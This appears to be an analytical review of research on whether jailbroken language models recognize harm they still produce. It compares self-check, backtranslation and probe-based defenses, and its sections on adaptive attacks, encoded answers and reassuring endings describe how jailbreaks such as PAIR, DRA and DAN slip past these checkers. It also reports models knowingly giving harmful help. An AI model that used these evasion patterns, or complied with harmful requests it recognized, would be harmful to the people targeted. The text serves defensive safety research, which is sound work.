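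Their results also show why comparing raw rates between studies is risky. With no defense, Qwen2.5-7B stopped 47% of AutoDAN prompts and 3% of ReNeLLM prompts in their tests, while Zhao and colleagues report 14.0% and 20.4% for the same model and attacks. These figures depend on the prompts, settings and judges, so catch rates from one study may not hold in another either.

### One checker for 49 models

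*PandaGuard* covers many more targets than the other comparisons. Its benchmark includes 19 attacks, nine defenses and 49 models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But Llama-3.1-8B is the helper model in every defense, so the results don't show whether the other models recognize harm in their own answers.

The study singles out the self-check of Phute and colleagues as very effective at reducing attack success, but with a notable loss of answer quality on harmless requests. Its discussion of the results doesn't mention backtranslation. The quality loss probably comes from false alarms. Qwen and Mistral lost only 3% and 6% of their overall JustEval scores with self-checking. Llama may raise more false alarms, or the self-check question may have been worded differently.

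The undefended results are more useful for estimating the gap. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered fewer than 3% of the attacks, so the share they answered despite being able to recognize the harm in their answers must also be below 3% on this test. This limit applies only to fixed attacks and a strict definition of success, which requires the judge to give an answer the maximum harm score of 10. DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 20%, so its gap could be much larger, but measuring it would require DeepSeek-R1 to check its own answers.

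These comparisons come closest to testing a reasoning model on its own output with Qwen3, which Yang and colleagues class as reasoning-enhanced, but they test it only with backtranslation. None of them tests a closed model or a 2026 frontier model checking itself, or varies the size of a model that judges its own answers. The self-check results on Qwen and Mistral come from models with about 7 billion parameters.

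## Cases in which the checks fail

A self-check or backtranslation can fail by passing a harmful answer or by blocking a harmless one. Passing a harmful answer is evidence that the model failed to recognize harm only if the text it checked showed the harm in a form it could read. If the answer hid the harm, or the target model agreed to a request that it would have called harmful if asked, the miss has another cause and doesn't show that the gap between recognizing harm and refusing is smaller.

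### Harm that the checker overlooks

When Qwen2.5-7B checked its own answers to DRA, the attack that disguises a request until the model reconstructs it, it caught only 38% of the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues also tested the signal behind their own defense. At random points in the answer, software adds the words "Note that this is" and calculates the probability the model assigns to "illegal and unethical" coming next. With no extra training of the model, this probe caught 92% of the harmful DRA answers, which suggests that Qwen can recognize harm that its self-check misses. The probe flagged 23 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, so it wasn't simply flagging everything.

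The probe therefore found signs inside Qwen of most of the harm that its self-check missed, and these misses don't narrow the gap. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probe runs inside the original conversation, where the prompt may help the model recognize the harm, while the self-check normally sees only the answer.

Backtranslation failed similarly on Llama 3.1, where it caught only six of the 71 REDA attacks that Llama answered. The probe caught 61 of them, again without training. This makes it more likely that the fault was in the procedure, for example in its phrase list or filter, and not in Llama's ability to recognize harm.

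The wording of a test can make a model seem unable to recognize harmful prompts when it can. Yang and colleagues detect harmful prompts by comparing how likely a model is to begin its response with a refusal or with an agreement. When they wrote these openings by hand, Qwen3-8B gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. When they used openings that a search had found for that model, the figure was 84%.

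Some misses are harder to explain this way. Qwen answered about 14% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully without any jailbreak, and its self-check caught only a quarter of those answers. Backtranslation caught 45%, and a fine-tuned version of the probe caught 35%. One other defense in the study caught them all, but it also refused 165 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. Because the requests were plain and there was no reason to disguise the answers, these misses are the study's best candidates for harm that Qwen doesn't recognize, and they do narrow the gap.

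The misses may also include answers that weren't harmful. Zhao and colleagues used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to decide which answers were harmful, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reasons to distrust such judges. It compared four of them, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard because people labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Llama Guard 3 is surely more accurate on an ordinary mix of answers, but it may be less accurate on the answers that remain after a model has refused most requests, because most refusals are missing there too.

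### Answers that hide the harm

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model writes a guide to identity theft. Their probe measures how unlikely the model would be to produce the words "illegal and unethical", and a value below 2.0 triggers the defense. The value is 4.37 after the introduction. It falls to 0.07 after a line about finding stolen personal data, then rises to 5.29 after the closing sentence, which presents the guide as a way for people to protect themselves. A probe run only at the end would have let the guide through.

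The fine-tuned probe often missed harm when it ran only after the finished answer. On Qwen, it then raised the defense success rate against AutoDAN-Turbo from 26.7% to just 28.8%. When it also ran at 5% of the steps while Qwen was writing the answer, the rate was 93.1%. The model and the attack were the same, so the misses at the end reflect the timing of the test and aren't evidence against a gap between recognizing harm and refusing. A reassuring ending also doesn't hide harm from every check. Qwen's self-check, which reads the whole answer, caught 83% of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks that Qwen had answered.

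Encoded answers are a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues list ciphers among the limits of backtranslation and say that the inferring model may not be able to handle them directly. They didn't test any, so they report no failure rate. The procedure could fail in at least two places. The inferring model may be unable to decode the answer, and then it can't infer the request. Even if it infers the request correctly, the likelihood filter may discard the result. The target model would normally answer a plain English request in plain English, so it would assign the encoded text a low probability.

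In a self-check, the model reads encoded text that it wrote itself, so it presumably has some grasp of the code. But its ability to judge harm may not extend to encoded text, as Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization predicts. Researchers could test this by having the model translate its answer into English and judge both versions. If it flagged only the translation, it could recognize the harm in English but not in the code. If it flagged neither, that would be evidence that it didn't recognize the harm even in English. Without such a test, either explanation could account for a missed encoded answer.

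Other answers look innocent because their text contains little or no harm. Brown and colleagues treat a request to teach children how to access and use firearms as harmful. A sample answer in their appendix is a gun-safety lesson that tells parents to begin with age-appropriate education and to teach children to treat every firearm as loaded. A checker given only this text could reasonably label it safe. Backtranslation would probably infer a question about gun safety, which the target model would answer. If the user meant something worse, no model could recognize that from the text.

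Such a miss does not affect the gap, and arguably should not count as a miss. Giving the checker the prompt would show it the user's stated purpose, but would also expose it to any persuasion or role-play that the output-only check was designed to exclude.

### An accurate guess that the target accepts

Backtranslation can recover the request correctly and still fail if the target model doesn't refuse it. Wang and colleagues warn that the method may not work on a model without safety training.

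Mistral-7B comes closest to a reported case. Zhao and colleagues gave it the HEx-PHI requests without jailbreak wording, and it answered more than half of them harmfully. Backtranslation let a third of those answers through. An accurate guess at each request would have been close to the original, which Mistral had just answered. The study doesn't include the guesses, so some may have been too mild to refuse, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

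Over the seven jailbreaks in the same study, Mistral's self-check stopped 93.6% of attacks and backtranslation stopped 75.1%. So in at least 18.5% of attacks, Mistral judged an answer harmful that backtranslation had let pass, assuming both defenses worked from the same or very similar answers. When backtranslation fails because the target model accepts a harmful request, the failure is an example of the recognition-refusal gap and can't be evidence against it.

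The software can also miss a refusal by the target. Wang and colleagues tried a faster version in which the target writes only the first 20 tokens of its second answer. Defense success against GCG on Vicuna fell from 98% to 96%, a difference of one prompt in 50. Vicuna may have refused that prompt after the 20-token cutoff, in which case the software missed the refusal even though Vicuna had recognized the harm.

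### Harmless text that the checker flags

False alarms can make the gap look larger than it is, because they show that some of a checker's successes may be luck. In the study by Brown and colleagues, Vicuna-7B flagged about 3% of its own harmless answers when it saw only the answer, and the F1 scores imply that it flagged about 8% when it also saw the prompt. For Llama 2's answers with their prompts, the figure was about 13%. None of these prompts had an attack suffix.

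A false-alarm rate of 8% takes eight points off Vicuna's discrimination score, which narrows the measured gap slightly. This doesn't necessarily mean that Vicuna understands harm any less well when it sees the prompt. Any check needs a cut-off between harmful and harmless, and a stricter cut-off misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Zhao and colleagues measured this trade-off by trying several cut-offs for the untrained probe on the same Qwen model, using three attacks. With the strictest cut-off, the probe stopped 93.1% of the attacks and refused 38 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. With the most lenient, it stopped 75.1% and refused 10.

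A self-check that outputs only yes or no also has a cut-off, but researchers can't see it or adjust it directly. They can only change the question and measure both kinds of error again.

### When PAIR can query the defended system

Defenses that do well against fixed attacks often weaken when the attacker can adapt to them. Wang and colleagues tested this by running PAIR against the whole defended system. The table shows defense success rates for backtranslation and the response check, in which the target model rates its own answer.

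| Target | Backtranslation, fixed PAIR | Backtranslation, adaptive PAIR | Response check, fixed PAIR | Response check, adaptive PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 76% | 66% | 46% |
| Llama 2 | 98% | 94% | 82% | 68% |
| Vicuna | 94% | 56% | 32% | 6% |

Both defenses did worse on all three models. Each test used 50 requests, so the drop on GPT-3.5 from 88% to 76% is six requests and could be due to chance. The drop on Vicuna is 19 requests, which is almost certainly too many to be explained by chance.

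Backtranslation's catch rate for Vicuna in the adaptive test can't be determined from the reported results. PAIR wrote new prompts for that test, and the study doesn't report how many of them Vicuna would have answered without the defense. If it would have answered all 50, backtranslation caught 28 of them, or 56%. If it would have answered only the 22 that got through, backtranslation caught none. The true catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 56%. Applying the formula to Vicuna's defense success rates, 8% undefended and 56% in the adaptive test, would give 52%, but this number has no clear meaning because the two rates come from different prompts.

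The number of attempts matters too. In the fixed test, the defended system normally faces one finished prompt per request. In the adaptive test, PAIR could make up to 60 attempts per request and needed only one to succeed. Backtranslation caught about 93% of the fixed PAIR attacks that Vicuna answered. If it caught harmful answers at the same rate in the adaptive test, and its errors were independent, its chance of catching all of eight or nine harmful answers to a request would be about 56%, the same as the adaptive score. Real errors aren't independent, because some requests are harder to infer than others. But the calculation shows that the score could fall this far without any change in how often Vicuna refuses an inferred request.

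Repeated attempts also create more chances for the outside judge to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that attacks that sample many answers benefit disproportionately from these errors. Some of PAIR's 22 successes against Vicuna may be such errors, although Wang and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4, and counted only answers that received its top rating.

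The study also does not report which step failed in those 22 cases. Vicuna may have inferred an innocent request, the filter may have discarded a correct guess, or Vicuna may have answered a correctly inferred request. Only the last would be evidence about how Vicuna responds to a plainly stated request. The adaptive result is therefore weak evidence about recognition, though it is good evidence that backtranslation is less secure than its scores against fixed attacks suggest.

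### Attacks that target the self-check

Brown and colleagues designed several attacks to make the target answer and the checker label the result safe. Their report is more useful for estimating recognition because it gives, for the same prompts, both the share that the target answered and the share that also got past the checker. The catch-rate formula applies even though the attacks are adaptive.

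The table shows the most successful attack against each defended system. The target is Vicuna when the checker is Vicuna or GPT-4, and Llama 2 when the checker is Llama 2.

| Checker | What it reads | Fixed attacks that got through | Adaptive attacks the target answered | Adaptive attacks that got through | Catch rate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Answer only | 0% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
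| Llama 2 | Answer only | 1% | 23% | 21% | 9% |
| Vicuna | Prompt and answer | 3% | 57% | 49% | 14% |
| Llama 2 | Prompt and answer | 2% | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | Prompt and answer | 0% | 43% | 10% | 77% |

Vicuna's output-only check gave the strongest evidence for a gap under the fixed attack, where it caught all 95 answers counted as harmful. Under the adaptive attack, it caught none of 67. Hiding the user's prompt was meant to protect the checker, but the prompt can still influence the answer, which the checker has to read.

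GPT-4 held up much better, letting through at most 10% of attacks, but this may not have been a full test. Vicuna answered exactly 43% of the prompts whether GPT-4 or Vicuna was the checker, so the researchers probably prepared one set of prompts against Vicuna and reused it. If so, the attack wasn't adapted to GPT-4. GPT-4 was also judging another model's answers, so its score doesn't measure a gap within one model.

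### Is the defended system still safer?

Brown and colleagues reply that even under these attacks, the defended system does better than the target model alone. In their worst case for Vicuna, 67% of attacks succeeded with the defense, compared with 95% without it. For Llama 2, the figures were 44% with the defense and 45% without it.

The claim is true of these numbers, but the comparison is misleading because the figures come from different attacks. On the same prompts, the checker helped substantially on Llama 2 and not at all on Vicuna, the opposite of what the comparison suggests. Vicuna's checker stopped none of the 67 answers, so the rate fell from 95% to 67% only because the adaptive prompts were worse at getting Vicuna to answer. Llama 2 answered 66% of the adaptive prompts, and its checker stopped a third of those answers, which brought the rate down to 44%. The 45% in the comparison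 came from a weaker attack.

An attacker who has to defeat both the target and the checker may succeed less often against the target. If that trade-off is unavoidable, the defense has made Vicuna safer even though its checker caught nothing. But Llama 2 answered more of the adaptive prompts than of the fixed ones in the worst case, so the trade-off isn't universal. Brown and colleagues also say that their attacks are baselines and not the strongest possible, so a stronger attack might reverse some or all of the drop in success rate on Vicuna.

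In either case, the reply is about the security of the whole system. A lower attack success rate against the target doesn't show what the checker can recognize.

### Was the recognition missing or suppressed?

When an attack fools the checker, the model may never have recognized this kind of harm, or the attack may have stopped it from giving the judgment it would otherwise have given. The results for Vicuna and Llama 2 favor the second explanation. Brown and colleagues tested the combined check on 100 harmful requests under both fixed and adaptive attacks. The share of attacks that got through rose from 3% with fixed attacks to 49% with adaptive ones for Vicuna, and from 2% to 44% for Llama 2. The requests and models were the same, so a general inability to recognize this kind of harm can't explain the difference.

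In the prompt-only tests, Llama 2 flagged all 100 harmful requests under the fixed attack but none under one of the adaptive attacks. This drop looks even more like suppression than the earlier results do. However, Llama 2 also flagged every harmless request that carried the fixed attack's suffix, so its perfect score may never have reflected recognition of harm. It may have reacted to that odd suffix and accepted the different one in the adaptive attack, with the request itself making little difference in either test.

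An attack that has to satisfy two aims could also produce weaker answers, and Brown and colleagues count any answer without refusal words as harmful. In their printed example of a successful attack on the output-only check, Vicuna writes about breaking into a government database. It first warns that this is illegal and can have serious consequences, then gives two general steps about finding weaknesses and making a plan. Vicuna, acting as the checker, passed this text. That verdict is defensible because the steps contain almost no usable help. But Vicuna had itself just called the act illegal, which is some sign that the attack had not removed its ability to associate the request with wrongdoing.

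A better test would keep the harmful content fixed and change only the material meant to mislead the checker. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests separate safety judges this way, by checking whether a judge that flags a harmful answer will pass a version with the same harm in a different form. Researchers could test Vicuna similarly by removing the misleading material from the 67 answers it passed and asking it to judge them again. If it flagged most of them, suppression would be the right explanation. If it still passed them, either the answers were less harmful than the scoring implied or Vicuna couldn't recognize the harm in them.

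Even with clear evidence of suppression, a yes-or-no verdict can't show whether the attack changes only Vicuna's answer or also its internal representation of the text. In the first case, Vicuna still represents the text as harmful but replies "safe". In the second, it doesn't recognize the harm while under attack, although it could at other times.

Brown and colleagues argue that an attack damaging a model's ability to classify harmful input would be "a far stronger attack" than the suffixes they began with. Their own adaptive tests come close to such an attack. A self-check verdict is model output, like a refusal, so an attacker who can influence the text may be able to change both. The high catch rates under fixed attacks are therefore good evidence that Vicuna and Llama 2 can recognize much of the harm they produce, but not that this recognition is harder to suppress than refusal.

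## Other measurements of recognition and refusal

Self-checks and backtranslation test harm recognition after the attack, using the model's finished answer. Other methods measure the model's internal signals while it processes the jailbreak prompt, or ask it for a judgment when there is no jailbreak. If these methods find recognition in the same cases, the defense results are less likely to be an artifact of how the checks work.

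### The probability of a disclaimer

Yinzhi Zhao and colleagues, who compared defenses on Qwen and Mistral, call their own defense SafeProbing. It relies on the probe described earlier, a disclaimer test that measures how unlikely the model finds "illegal and unethical" after "Note that this is":

*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*dᵢ* | *x*, *y*, *s*, *d₁*, …, *dᵢ₋₁*)

Here *x* is the user's prompt, *y* is the answer so far, *s* is "Note that this is", and *dᵢ* is the *i*-th of the *n* tokens in "illegal and unethical". A low value means that the model gives the disclaimer a high probability. After each test, the model continues its answer as if the test had not been run.

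Nobody asks the model about harm in this test, and the jailbreak stays in the conversation, so a low value is closer to evidence of latent recognition than a verdict in a fresh conversation is.

The researchers compared the values for harmful and benign answers on unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. The two groups overlapped when the researchers tested only the finished answers, but separated much better when they took the lowest value each answer reached along the way. Repeated testing alone wouldn't produce this separation, because harmless answers also get many chances to reach a low value.

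In the identity theft guide, a late test missed the signal because the answer had a reassuring ending. A self-check covers the whole answer, but such an ending may still influence its verdict. When a self-check misses a harmful answer, the model could have recognized the harm earlier, and the check came too late to detect it.

The effect of timing varies by model. The table shows defense success rates averaged over AutoDAN-Turbo, DRA and ReNeLLM. Its two disclaimer tests use the fine-tuned checker.

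| Model | One disclaimer test at the end | Disclaimer tests at 5% of steps | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 89% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 97% | 91% |

Qwen does badly on the late disclaimer test and has the weaker self-check, while Mistral does well on both. We would expect this if late checks miss recognition that fades, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

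### Why the headline result is not evidence of latent recognition

SafeProbing's best-known figure is a 95.1% defense success rate on Qwen, averaged over seven attacks. The researchers measured it on a copy of Qwen they had trained to assign the disclaimer a higher probability after harmful text than after harmless text. That training may have created some of the signal, so the figure can't show what Qwen recognized during the jailbreak.

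The untrained version provides better evidence about recognition. On the three attacks in the table, it raised Qwen's average defense success rate from 17.6% to 90.3%, a catch rate of 88%, and training added less than three points. Training mattered more on Mistral, where the untrained version reached 87.4% and the trained one 97.8%. Mistral's ordinary self-check, at 91%, did slightly better than the untrained disclaimer test. The two methods give similar results for Mistral, but the disclaimer test detects far more recognition in Qwen.

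The untrained signal was weaker on other models when DRA disguised the request. It caught only 43% to 46% of the harmful DRA answers from Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.

The choice of phrase also matters. On the same AutoDAN answers, unmodified Qwen had an average value of 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". With a cut-off of 2.0, the second phrase would have caught almost nothing. The researchers chose between phrases by their values on harmful answers, but a phrase can score low just because it is common. "Illegal and unethical" is informative because its values were also compared with those on harmless answers.

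All of this evidence is correlational. The disclaimer is more likely when an answer is harmful, but the researchers didn't change the underlying signal to see whether Qwen would then refuse. In SafeProbing, the software rather than the model stops the answer.

### Directions for harmfulness and refusal

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. A direction is a pattern of differences in those numbers that separates two kinds of input. Researchers usually find one by subtracting averages:

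direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

Researchers can then measure how far a new prompt lies along the direction. They can also add the direction to the model's internal state to test whether it affects behavior.

Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent harmfulness and refusal at different points in the input, and they calculated a direction for each. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse in up to 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction did so in up to 100%.

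To tell the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers used a task in which recognizing harm would not lead to a refusal. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

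This is causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's stated judgment. The added question is much like a self-check on the prompt, so the result also suggests that a self-check's verdict can depend on a representation of harm and isn't just another form of refusal. The evidence that the harmfulness direction drives refusal is less consistent. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, this direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did.

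For jailbreaks, the researchers only measured the signal. They classed a prompt as harmful if the model's internal state was closer to the average for harmful prompts than to the average for harmless ones. The table shows how often this method identified harmful prompts that the model had answered.

| Prompts that the model answered | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
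| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

The false-alarm rates were 0%, 21.5% and 8.4% on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. These are hard cases, and the signal does not just reflect the models' decisions to refuse, since that would give rates near 100%.

The suffix results match the self-check by Brown and colleagues, which caught all 95 answers that Vicuna gave to suffix attacks. But as with the prompt-only checks in that study, the models may be reacting to the strange text rather than to the harmful request. The signal comes from the last token of the user's message, which is the end of the suffix, and the comparison includes no harmless requests with a suffix.

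With persuasion, by contrast, the signal was missing for a quarter of the successful prompts on Qwen2 and for more than half on Llama 2. If a later check catches the answers to these prompts, it may be detecting harm that only became apparent in the answer. Backtranslation also performed worst against persuasion in the original tests, although the target there was GPT-3.5.

Refusal can disappear while the harmfulness signal stays. The researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the signal hardly changed. No prompt had hidden the harm, so it is unlikely that the models complied because they failed to recognize it.

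The researchers describe their work as an existence proof. They tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and warn that larger ones may differ. They also report that the detector can fail on requests unlike those used to build it.

### Signals that appear during the answer

A signal in the prompt can't show what the model recognizes once it has begun to answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the harmfulness and refusal directions in the response as well, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They averaged the internal states over the first 32 tokens of each response, then took the difference between harmful and benign answers as the harmfulness direction and the difference between refusals and harmful answers as the refusal direction.

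They then measured three attacks. DAN gives the model an unrestricted persona, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides the request in computer code. The results below are for Llama.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
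| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

DAN looks like the standard case of a gap between recognition and refusal, because the model represents the request as harmful but its refusal signal is low. With PAIR, the harmfulness signal appears only when the model begins to answer. A self-check could catch the answers to both attacks without showing this difference. Backtranslation and self-checks did well against fixed PAIR attacks on several models, but in some of those successes the model may have recognized the harm only from the answer.

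The PAIR result doesn't fit the usual explanation of jailbreaks very well. The refusal signal was active before the answer began, but the model complied anyway. Chua and colleagues argue that refusal signals during the answer come too late to change it, but this can't explain why an earlier signal had no effect.

The response signal may partly track dangerous subject matter, because the harmful and benign answers used to define it were about different topics. An article about preventing a crime might produce some of the same signal as instructions for committing it. The plotted values come from the point in the response where each attack's signal was strongest, so the signal was weaker elsewhere. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were clearly separate in Llama's later layers but largely coincided at layer 12.

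On unmodified models, these signals only correlate with harmful answers. The researchers then trained models to activate both directions together on harmful inputs. This cut average attack success by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. Linking recognition to refusal may therefore be useful, but the training also included example refusals for the model to imitate, so it's unclear how much of the drop, if any, came from the link. The drop also doesn't show that the signals controlled refusal before the training.

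### Removing the ability to give harmful answers

Pruning means setting some of a model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training, to zero. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, researchers used it to test whether a model needs the same weights to produce harmful answers and to recognize harm. They gave each weight *W* a score:

*I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

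*L* measures how unlikely the model finds a given harmful answer. A negative score means that removing a weight should make the answer less likely. The researchers pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Pruning about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B and two larger Qwen2.5 models. For Llama, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights out of 8 billion. Pruning weights chosen using only malware examples also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks.

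The pruned models also refused more harmless requests, so some of the pruned weights had probably been suppressing refusal. But more frequent refusal can't explain the whole effect, because when the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text instead of usable help.

Removing these weights gives causal evidence about harmful generation, and the researchers say the weights are necessary for it but not sufficient. Recognition survived the removal, so it must depend at least partly on other weights. That makes a gap between recognition and refusal easier to understand, because a model could have both abilities without one controlling the other. The evidence doesn't show how often a jailbroken model recognizes harm in what it is writing.

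### Asking the same model for a judgment and for help

A model's judgment and behavior can also be compared without a jailbreak. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven areas and gave them to five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters. Each scenario had two versions, one asking the model to identify the harm and recommend protections and the other asking for help in committing it. Running each version three times on each model produced 4,200 responses.

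A model-scenario pair counted as recognition with compliance if the model scored at least 4 out of 5 for identifying the harm and at least 3 out of 5 for harmful guidance. The last column below divides the second figure by the first. The result is only roughly equivalent to the catch rate because the first figure counts individual responses and the second counts pairs.

| Area | Gave harmful help | Recognized the harm and helped (95% interval) | Approximate share of help given with recognition |
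|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% (1–8%) | 27% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% (7–20%) | 60% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% (8–21%) | 57% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% (8–21%) | 56% |
| Labor abuse | 49.7% | 39% (29–49%) | 78% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% (43–63%) | 76% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% (71–87%) | 92% |

With the same models and no jailbreak, the gap ranges from 4% to 79%. It is small for trafficking requests, mainly because the models usually refused them. The models nearly always helped with surveillance requests, and could nearly always describe the harm when asked.

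The two defenses should differ on surveillance requests. A self-check might flag the answers, because the models can identify the harm. Backtranslation would probably let them through, as it did with many of Mistral's answers, because the models rarely refuse such requests when they are made openly.

Compliance here may not be a failure of safety training, though. Much workplace monitoring is legal, and a developer may want a model to help with it and still be able to discuss its effect on civil liberties. A model can identify a possible harm without judging that it should refuse. Bugaud observes that compliance is highest in the areas with the least criminal law, but doesn't claim that the law is the cause.

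The recognition scores are also probably too high, because the judgment prompts stated that there was a harm to identify and there were no harmless scenarios to measure false alarms. Some of the requests for help also contained more than a plain request. In 81% of them the user claimed a role such as official or manager, and 47% presented the task as engineering or design. The automated judge that scored the responses, Gemma 3, was also one of the five models. When Llama 3.3 rescored 140 responses, the two judges agreed 94.9% of the time on whether the model had given harmful help.

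Most of these gaps are far larger than the roughly 5% gap that Yang and colleagues found with content-moderation prompts and a more neutral question. The difference may come from the topics, the prompts or both.

Bugaud also tested five closed models through GitHub's Copilot product. Average compliance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1, which reached 35% on surveillance and scientific fraud. A model can show a gap between knowledge and action only when it complies, so these rates are rough upper limits on the gap for these scenarios. They describe the whole product, and Copilot's own instructions and filters may have blocked some answers. Bugaud says that the gap reappears in these models, but the main example is Opus discussing harms and then refusing to help with them, which is what a safe model should do.

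### Scoring recognition and refusal separately

Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, study models that read both images and text, and score recognition and refusal from a single response. An automated judge checks whether the response shows awareness of the specific hazard and, in a separate call, whether it withholds the requested help.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
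| Showed awareness of the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Showed no awareness | Blind refusal | Deflection |

Informed compliance corresponds to the recognition-refusal gap. The researchers don't report how often each of the four outcomes occurred, so the scheme gives no estimate of the gap's size. The scheme would be useful for testing defenses, because a defense success rate counts genuine and blind refusals together.

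The scheme and a self-check would also give different results on many jailbreaks. If a model begins "Sure, here is" and gives harmful instructions without a warning, the judge would call the response deflection because it shows no awareness of harm. If the model then flags the same text in a self-check, the answer counts toward the gap. Vicuna's 95 flagged answers could therefore include many that this scheme would class as missed recognition. Scoring the response finds recognition only when the model puts it into words, while a self-check may find some that arose only because of the self-check question or the finished answer.

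### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The measurements agree most on attacks that state the request openly. Self-checks and internal signals both detect recognition in nearly all successful suffix attacks, although only the output-only self-check is unaffected by how odd the prompts look. The measurements also tend to weaken together when an attack disguises the purpose of the request. The harmfulness signal is often missing under persuasion and stays weak under CodeAttack, and DRA weakens Qwen's self-check and the disclaimer test on three other models.

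The clearest disagreement is over Qwen's DRA answers, where the untrained disclaimer test caught most of the harm that the self-check missed. But the test scored lower on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GLM-4, so when a self-check misses harm, we can't assume that the model recognized it without reporting it.

Results also conflict on whether recognition controls refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. Lee and colleagues tried removing directions from a Qwen vision-language model they had trained to refuse requests that are harmful only when combined with an image. Four of their methods found directions that perfectly separated the harmful combinations from similar harmless ones. Removing those directions lowered the share of safe responses by only 2.5 to 7.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 10.5 points. The methods with the largest effects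 left about half or more of the model's responses incoherent.

Both results can be true, because a signal may be enough to trigger a refusal without being necessary for one. The model's activity also varied little along some of the removed directions, so removing them may have changed too little to test their role. But the experiment shows that we can identify harm almost perfectly from a signal and still learn little about what makes the model refuse.

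This matters less for a self-check, where software acts on the model's judgment, than for backtranslation, which needs the model to refuse.
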